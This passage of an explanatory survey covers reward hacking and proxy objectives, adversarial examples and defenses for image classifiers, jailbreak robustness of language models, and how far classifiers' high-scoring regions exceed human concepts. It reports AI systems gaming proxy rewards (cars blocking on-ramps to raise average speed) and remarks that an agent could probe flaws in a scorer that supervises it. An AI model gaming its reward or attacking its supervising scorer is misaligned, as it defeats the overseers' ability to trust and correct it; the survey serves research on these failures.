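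They also prove that the best policy's true value can grow without limit as the designers weaken a KL penalty used in training. This happens if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent, the proxy has a continuous distribution, and the true value has no upper limit.

The pessimistic theorem shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training increases both reward and divergence, which may allow real improvement. Designers can also rule out this particular failure by capping the reward, but the cap can cause other harm. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

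### When a proxy counts as hackable

The results so far concern how much true value a search gains or loses. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a stricter test in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, no amount of optimization that raises it can lower the true reward.

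Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable, because no choice that raises the proxy lowers the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives one point for cleaning the attic and none for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

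Randomness makes even the better proxy hackable. Suppose one robot cleans the attic and bedroom 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the bedroom and kitchen. The first robot averages 1.2 on both the proxy and the true reward, while the second gets 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the robot may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or is trivial, meaning that one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The same is true when we consider only policies that score close to the highest possible proxy reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, however, there is always a nontrivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies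 differently from the true reward.

The pessimistic theorem depends on counting every reversal, however small and however unlikely a search is to encounter it. Real learned rewards almost certainly fail such a test, but this is weak evidence of how much damage optimization will do. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking." Their definition also counts harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would be hackable because some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, although a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes.

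*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy in a way that most useful proxies can satisfy. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

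One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher. The cars optimized for average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move faster but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

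Correlation alone gives no protection against this, but correlation combined with a limit on how far the policy moves does. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the move by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which equals C − 1. If a policy never does anything that the base policy would never do, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. Whenever the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved.

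Suppose that, in best-of-n sampling, the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy scores are normally distributed. The formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.44 standard deviations for the best of 4 and 0.19 for the best of 16, but no gain for the best of 25. If the errors were independent and normal, the true gain for the best of 16 would be about 1.4. The guarantee is much weaker because it has to hold for every pattern of errors with the same correlation.

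In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train policies against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, and they prove a similar bound. It raises the guarantee for the best of 4 to 0.54, but it also no longer guarantees anything by the best of 25. They emphasize that the correlation implies nothing about situations the base policy never reaches, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

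The χ² divergence is also large for the policy that gives a response with an enormous error once in 100,000 times. That policy has a χ² divergence of about 100 million but a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, because χ² divergence depends on the full ratio by which an output has become more likely, while KL divergence depends only on the logarithm of that ratio.

For an agent that acts over many steps, the divergence has to account for the situations the agent reaches as well as the action it chooses in each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that slightly smaller insulin doses at each step could, over time, push blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

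### Tails and independence in real reward models

Whether real errors are heavy-tailed is partly an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal in two of the three tests. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was less clear but consistent with a light tail. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

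Random samples reveal little about the most extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token strings with high rewards. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses. But the chat model was so unlikely to produce this string that a policy using it for 1% of responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and would gain less than 0.03 points in average reward. A policy therefore couldn't use this string to gain much reward while staying close to the chat model. A stronger search might find more, as Zhang and colleagues did when they used reinforcement learning against a different reward model.

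Independence is harder to defend than the assumption of light tails. If errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, optimization should keep improving the outputs. Gao and colleagues observed that the true objective eventually fell, so at least one assumption must have failed in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true value are related, although they can't rule out heavy tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

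Kwa and colleagues also show that a small change in the assumptions can make the optimistic result fail. Suppose true value is normal with variance 1, and the scorer's error is normal with variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This scorer is more accurate than one with the same noise everywhere, and its errors still average zero at every level of true value. But strong selection picks almost only outputs from the middle range, because only they can have large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true value as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because outputs near the top of the middle range need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. Either way, the average stops growing. With the same noise everywhere, it would have grown without limit, because excellent outputs would have been as likely as mediocre ones to receive large positive errors.

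Another reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gave an example of how error and true value can be related in practice. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. Such errors appear when the optimizer moves into conditions the designers never sampled, so they don't resemble random noise.

Errors are more likely to be independent when a search stays among familiar outputs and the errors have many small causes, such as raters who occasionally click the wrong button. A best-of-n search with a small n over a generator's usual answers may roughly meet these conditions, but reinforcement learning can violate them if it runs long enough.

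## Adversarial examples and the state of defenses against them

Reinforcement learning can move a generator far from its usual outputs, to ones on which nobody has checked the scorer. Researchers have spent more than a decade on what looks like a much easier problem, defending image classifiers against slight changes to the pixels of an ordinary photograph. An attacker can nearly always find changes that make a network with ordinary training give the wrong answer, and still succeeds on about a quarter of small test images against the best-defended networks.

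### Small changes that alter the answer

An adversarial example is an input that a search has altered slightly to cause an error. For an image x with the correct label y and a classifier f, it is an input x + δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number in the image. The threat model defines what the attacker may do by specifying a norm, which measures the size of δ, and a radius ε, which limits it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

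The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 1, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. The attacker knows all the network's weights and may change each number by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after the worst allowed perturbation that known attacks can find. Its clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unaltered.

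Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found changes that people could hardly see. Networks with a different design or different training images also misclassified many of the altered images. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini illustrates the discovery with a photograph of a tabby cat in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A network labels the original as a cat with 88% confidence and a visually identical copy as guacamole with 99% confidence.

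Carlini points out that an attack uses the same calculation as training. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures the network's error, while an attack adjusts the input to raise it. Gradient ascent toward the most cat-like image also uses this calculation, but the search doesn't have to stay close to a photograph. If a scorer fails within 8/255 of a photograph, an optimizer can therefore find errors very near ordinary inputs. A scorer that passes this test may still fail further away. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, accordingly treat resistance to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

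### Thousands of tiny changes that add up

In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained these errors by simple addition. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of an image's n numbers. An attacker who raises every number with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every number with a negative weight by ε, raises the score by

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · n · m,

where m is the average size of the weights. No single change exceeds ε, but the total grows with n.

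For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 and ε is 8/255. If every weight is 0.02 or −0.02, the attack raises the score by 0.0314 × 0.02 × 3,072, or 1.93. If the pixel values vary independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score has a standard deviation of 0.25 × 0.02 × √3,072, or 0.28, so the attack moves it by about seven standard deviations. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by an eighth of a standard deviation. The attack therefore moves the score √n times as far as random noise typically does, which is 55 times here and 388 times for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

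Real networks consist largely of weighted sums, although they aren't linear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one step along the sign of the gradient was often enough to fool them, which suggests that they respond almost linearly over short distances. This linear argument doesn't prove that every network with many inputs is fragile. Neighboring pixels in photographs resemble each other, so a network with smoothly varying weights would respond more strongly to ordinary differences between images, and the attack would have a smaller effect by comparison. Some defended networks also resist attacks far better than ordinary ones with the same number of inputs.

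*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) traces part of the weakness to the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of features for each class. Wang replaced it with a distance layer, which chooses the class whose typical features are nearest to the input's. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the network with the distance layer remained accurate under tiny perturbations that could ruin the usual network's accuracy. But a plain distance layer lowered the robust accuracy of a defended ImageNet network from 58.3% to 55.1%, so the weighted sums can't be the whole explanation.

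### Patterns that predict the label and break easily

The addition argument does not explain why networks learn weights that an attacker can exploit. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues answered that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, even on new images, but that a small perturbation can reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features. Training favors anything that predicts the label, so networks learn these patterns along with features such as ears and wheels. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar patterns, which would explain why one altered image can fool several of them.

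In their main experiment, Ilyas et al. (2019) trained a network on images with wrong labels. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to the next class in the list, then changed the label to match. Cats, for example, were labeled "deer", although they still looked like cats to a person. They then tested the new network on ordinary, correctly labeled images. If it had learned only what people can see, it would have called real cats deer and scored close to zero. Instead, it classified 43.7% of the images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When they chose the wrong classes at random, accuracy was 63.3%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target classes.

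This shows that useful, fragile patterns exist and that attacks can exploit them, but not that all adversarial examples work this way. In a reply the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others and that taught a new network nothing useful about real images, so some errors evidently come from the quirks of a single network.

An example by Tsipras and colleagues shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose each image has 3,072 weak features, and each feature averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak feature identifies the animal only 54% of the time, but the sum of all of them is almost never wrong. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, can make a cat's sum look like a dog's. Now add one strong feature, such as ear shape,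 that is right 95% of the time and that the attacker's shift is too small to reverse. A classifier that uses the sum is nearly perfect on ordinary images but nearly always wrong under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time in both cases.

A cat score built on weak features would be accurate on photographs because those faint patterns do predict cats. An optimizer could still raise the score by adding the patterns to an image with no cat.

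### Training on attacked images

The main defense is adversarial training, in which an attack alters each training image and the network learns to classify the altered version correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

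where θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner part searches for the most damaging perturbation of each image, and the outer part searches for the weights that do best against these perturbations.

Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. This attack starts from a small random perturbation and shifts each number in it by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. It then trims any total change larger than 8/255 back to that limit and repeats, usually for ten steps. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each training step then takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

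A network may resist the attack it was trained on but fail against a better one. Researchers therefore usually score defenses with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth instead tries out changes to the image and keeps those that help. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 models, reports AutoAttack results. Because another attack could still succeed where these four fail, the leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that any accepted outside test has found.

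The table gives the best new CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench from each year, by that stricter figure.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first two years and by 8 in the next four. The 2024 entry is the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, and the leaderboard has no entries from 2025 or 2026. Papers from those years report slightly higher figures. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97%, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Wang fitted a more elaborate distance layer to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues,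 which raised its robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The 76.4% figure is less certain because it comes from a quarter of the test images and from a new test. Wang designed that test because standard attacks have trouble following gradients through this layer.

ImageNet tests normally use a radius of 4/255. The highest AutoAttack score for ImageNet on the RobustBench leaderboard is 62.12%, but it belongs to *MeanSparse* (2024), whose CIFAR-10 score fell under a better attack. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report 71.54% under AutoAttack, using larger models and many computer-generated training images. On small images, classifiers are much harder to defend when they must make finer distinctions. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten, the best RobustBench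 model has a robust accuracy of only 42.66%.

Four obstacles help explain why progress has been so slow. Robust training greatly reduces accuracy and requires a lot of computing power, there are theoretical limits on what training can achieve with a given amount of data, researchers have often tested defenses too weakly, and the usual threat models leave out most of the inputs that an attacker or optimizer could use.

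### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on defenses rarely compare their defended models with the best ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 defended models from RobustBench. On unaltered images, the defended models were less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two defended models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

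The gap in clean accuracy between defended and ordinary models depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The leading defended CIFAR-10 model, at 93.68%, is about a point below the ordinary network on the leaderboard. But the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%, so the defended model makes over twelve times as many errors on unaltered images. Part of that difference comes from design and extra training photographs rather than the defense. Bunzel's comparison, which matches models by design, is closer to the right one, although about half of its matches are approximate. The gap has also been narrowing. From 2019 to 2024, the average clean accuracy of new defended ImageNet models rose from 62.6% to 77.4%, while the best ordinary accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%.

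Tsipras and colleagues proved that no training method could avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in their example. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with a clean error rate of d has a robust accuracy of at most d · p/(1 − p). With p at 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary images can be at most 19% accurate under attack. An attacked cat has the weak features of a dog and the ears of a cat, just like an ordinary dog with misleading ears. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has to call most animals with this combination dogs, so it gets most attacked cats wrong.

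Photographs probably don't resemble this example. In 2020 Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images in standard datasets and found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes always differ by more than twice the usual radius, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on these images. The theorem shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but it doesn't establish how much of Bunzel's gap is unavoidable.

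### What more data and computing power achieve

A shortage of training data accounts for a large part of both clean and robust error. Wu, Song and colleagues trained one network on the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 training images and another on a set in which 90% of the images came from a generator trained to imitate them. The generated images raised clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4% and robust accuracy, measured with a single gradient attack, from 56.9% to 73.8%. A theorem that Schmidt and colleagues published in 2018 also supports this explanation. In a simple statistical model, a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

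More computing power also improves robust accuracy, but slowly. Wu, Song and colleagues started from a robust accuracy of 71.31%. Using a larger network added 0.9 points, training three times as much added 1.2 points, and combining a larger network with five times as much training added 3.7 points.

To see where this leads, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted the loss under attack with the formula

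L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. In their version, B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E remains. Their formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Even with unlimited realistic images, getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. Their best network used a little over 10²¹.

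The 90% limit is partly due to the test, because Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their original labels even to people. The estimate of the computation needed is extrapolated across nearly nine orders of magnitude and assumes current methods. By better balancing network size and data, they achieved the same robustness with a fifth less training computation. They conclude that real progress needs better algorithms and designs because relying on scale alone is impractical.

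Pan, Tang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RobustBench*, ask whether generated training images inflate the scores by resembling the test images too closely. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and found that robustness grew with the logarithm of both data and model size. But it tested the models with random changes, masks, corruptions and shifts in style, which are much weaker than a search guided by the network's gradients.

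### Guarantees instead of attacks

Attacks can only show that a network is vulnerable. If every attack tried fails, a better one may still succeed, so robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A certified defense gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within some radius can change the network's answer.

The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed into its standard form in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise in each number is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the answer "cat" for a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

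R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

The proof considers the network that is easiest to fool among all those with the same p. That network has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the attack. A perturbation of length r then lowers the share of "cat" answers from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The proof applies however the network works, but p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, so each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

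With σ at 0.25 and 99% of the copies labeled "cat", R is 0.58. The standard CIFAR-10 test allows every number in an image to change by 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, so this guarantee doesn't cover it. More noise would enlarge the radius but also make the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a photograph, changes each number by only a third of a brightness level.

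Other methods restrict the network itself. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studies networks whose output can never change by more than their input does. Their certified accuracy rose with more training data, then flattened unless the network also grew. The paper cites another group's certified accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10, but such results usually use an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. That is about a twelfth of 1.74, the largest ℓ2 norm a perturbation can have within the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. For that ℓ∞ radius, RobustBench lists a 2020 model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. Attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven bound is nearly exact, but its accuracy on clean images is only 44.73%.

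All these guarantees cover only a small region around each tested input, and an optimizer of a learned objective can leave that region.

### Why published defenses kept failing

Many defenses appeared to work because they disrupted the attack without removing the network's errors. Gradient attacks use the gradient to find a small change to the input that raises the loss. If a defense includes a step that is discontinuous or gives misleading gradients, the attack searches in the wrong direction and fails, so the network looks robust even though a different search finds adversarial examples.

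Carlini tested a defense from a leading computer security conference. The network classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, and the published attack, which should have lowered this figure, raised it to about 100%. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack moved in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. RobustBench lists four defenses from 2019 and 2020 with clean accuracy of about 90% and robust accuracy below 2%.

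Later cases are less extreme. *MeanSparse* adds a step to a network that removes small variations in its internal features. In the original evaluation, the step still gave a clear benefit when a small network was tested against an attack adapted to it. Adding the step to the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues raised its AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. A later test replaced the step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, and robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the step. *MeanSparse* would rank first on CIFAR-10 by AutoAttack alone, which shows how a leaderboard, like any selection by score, favors entries that its test overrates.

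The remedy is an adaptive attack, which an expert designs for each defense. RobustBench notes that such tests take a lot of time and can't be standardized, although Carlini says two days are enough for him to judge a defense of an image classifier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defenses written as exercises, but only 37% of those from real research code.

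Success on the exercises was also a poor predictor of success on real code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises but 13% of the real defenses, and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. Both models are now old, and current agents would probably do better. Adaptive tests that take little effort to run could expose a weak defense before anyone relies on it. A capable agent could also use the same skill to look for flaws in a scorer meant to supervise it.

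### Language models and attacks without a radius

Adaptive search also bypasses the safeguards of language models. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues argued that research on this problem is in a worse position than research on image classifiers. Failure is harder to define, because people disagree about which answers are harmful, while a wrong label is clearly an error. Attackers can use any text, rather than only images within a fixed radius of the original. Automated search over words is also inefficient compared with gradient search over images, and human experts were still finding better attacks at the time. Evaluators often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and attacks can fool that model too. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

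The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, has almost the same abstract but a much blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. It warns that another decade of research may not produce meaningful progress.

The most direct objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues discuss this in the 2025 version and accept that it may be true of typical attacks, but they think worst-case robustness has barely improved. Their own argument about weak tests undermines this reply, because if nobody can measure worst-case robustness reliably, nobody can show that it has stood still. The evidence better supports the claim that progress is very hard to verify than the stronger claim in the title.

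Another objection is that defending language models may be simpler than defending image classifiers. A classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, while some instructions are harmful in every context, so a language model can refuse to ever give them. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can take too many forms for anyone to check that a model never gives it. Others point out that researchers have moved from an artificial problem to a real one, which was bound to be harder. Rando and colleagues agree that the small-perturbation problem was always a simplification, but they want similarly precise problems for language models so that researchers can compare defenses.

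After Carlini's talk, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI also suggested that text may be easier to defend than images, because it gives an attacker far fewer choices than an image's continuous values do. Carlini agreed that this could make the problem much easier, but doubted that anyone would be able to tell whether a defense had worked.

The inputs to a reward model in reinforcement learning are also unrestricted, since the policy can submit any text it can produce. Training the reward model on attacks, as developers do with image classifiers, can therefore cover only the kinds of attack they have thought to search for. Carlini's reason for studying attackers also applies to reward models: if a determined attacker can't make a system fail, chance won't either. But a successful attack doesn't show that the system would fail in ordinary training, because the attack may use inputs that training would never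 reach. Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without also having to solve adversarial examples.

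## What a network counts as an instance of a concept, compared with people

Adversarial training covers inputs close to ordinary photographs. Once an optimizer moves beyond them, its result depends on which inputs the network scores highly anywhere in the input space.

The high-scoring region for a concept is the set of all inputs that a network scores above a chosen threshold. For images made of D numbers between 0 and 1, it is

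R = {x in [0, 1]^D : s(x) > t},

where s is the score and t is the threshold. People have a counterpart to this region, namely all the images they would confidently call cats. If the network's region extends far beyond the human one, an optimizer can reach a high score without producing a cat.

### Confident answers to meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for high-scoring images with gradient ascent and evolutionary algorithms. They easily found pictures that people could not recognize at all but that leading classifiers labeled with 99.99% confidence. One network labeled a picture of white static as a lion with certainty. The paper calls these pictures fooling images. Unlike adversarial examples, they don't have to resemble any photograph.

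A classifier trained to distinguish lions from buses has not been trained to distinguish either from static, so its errors on static are somewhat excusable. They still matter when its score is used as an objective, because the optimizer can produce static.

Some researchers have asked whether people see in these images what the networks do. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people asked to guess a network's label agreed with it reliably, even when the image looked like static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found the agreement weak and highly variable. It fell nearly to chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as which images people saw and which answers they could choose from. Much of the original agreement seems to have come from educated guesses based on color and other superficial clues.

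Feature visualization uses the same kind of search to show what a unit or a class score responds to. Plain gradient ascent on the pixels tends to produce noise, so researchers usually constrain the search. The resulting image then depends on the constraint as well as the network.

### Constraining the search or the classifier

Fort and Whitaker (2025) show in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* how much the constraint can matter. They built an image as a sum of components at many resolutions, from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, each enlarged to full size. They then adjusted these components, rather than the pixels directly, to maximize CLIP's similarity between the image and a caption. Each number in the 8 × 8 component controls a patch of about 28 by 28 pixels, so the pixels' gradients add up when they agree across the patch and cancel out when they form a fine pattern of pluses and minuses. They also shifted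 the image at random and added noise at every step, and averaged the gradients of three CLIP models.

Adjusting the pixels directly gave the usual noise-like pattern. Some structure appeared with the shifts, the noise and the three models. The search produced a coherent picture only when it also used the components, and it then took just 100 steps. The region for a caption must therefore contain both recognizable images and noise-like ones, and which an optimizer finds depends on how it searches. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the method because an unconstrained search can exploit the quirks of a single model.

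The constraint did not remove every shortcut. Fort and Whitaker had to penalize similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to stop CLIP from favoring images that spelled out the caption. Some CLIP models were also particularly bad generators, for no obvious reason. The evidence for image quality is mainly example pictures, with no ratings from people.

Adversarially training the classifier can also make the optimized images recognizable. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered images to raise an adversarially trained network's score for a chosen class. They started from random images with the average colors and correlations of that class's photographs, and limited how far each image could change. The results looked like members of the chosen class, such as dogs or birds, although the network classified only 45%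 of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

These pictures did well on one standard measure of image quality and poorly on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier labels images confidently, was 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then the best image generator, and 331.9 for real photographs. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often carry over to other networks and so make the classifier used for the Inception Score overconfident. The Inception Score is itself learned, and here it was too high for images found by a search that used a different network.

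A classifier can be robust and still rely on the wrong features. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a network may use backgrounds instead of objects when the task is too simple. They saw this in some robust classifiers trained only to tell horses from zebras.

### How many directions the region spans

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure high-scoring regions. They defined a classifier's region for a class as the set of all images to which the classifier assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from this region, they started with random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and took gradient steps to raise the probability. After each step, they brought any value outside that range back into it, and they stopped once the probability passed 0.9. They repeated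 the whole procedure up to a million times.

Their main measure of the samples' dimension is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. A second measure, the two-nearest-neighbor estimate, uses the distances from each sample to its closest and second-closest neighbors. It needs exponentially many samples in high dimensions, so it gives only a lower bound.

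| Scorer | Numbers per image | Participation ratio of the region | Participation ratio of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the second measure gives a dimension of at least 500 for the region and about 20 for photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign to a concept exponentially many images that people would not. They call this exponential misalignment.

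For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues set the threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.6. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25, so the region above 0.6 excludes typical photographs that match the caption. Samples from this region looked like noise, and an optimizer maximizing the score would reach much the same kind of region. As a control, they used the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its region had about the same dimension as those of real captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and its samples looked no different.

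A simple model connects dimension to adversarial examples. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions and is flat in the rest, and that its center and a test image are both random points in the cube. Along each direction, the squared distance between the two points averages 1/6. To reach the ellipsoid, the test image has to cover the whole distance in the D − d flat directions. In the other d directions it starts about √(d/6) from the center and only has to reach the surface. The expected squared distance is then roughly

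(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − r)²,

where r is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. For D = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues find that it falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. (The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and gives only 11 for the radii they simulated, which ran from 6 to 30, but a direct calculation of the nearest point confirms the 50.)

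Even a squared distance of 50 corresponds to a length of about 7, while the longest perturbation in the standard CIFAR-10 test is 1.74. The model explains why a region with more dimensions could be closer to every image, but not why real regions are close enough for the usual attacks to succeed.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to above 70%. As predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, and searches starting from noise had to move further to reach them. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest. Starting from photographs gave slightly shorter distances and the same pattern. A smaller set of ImageNet networks also showed both trends.

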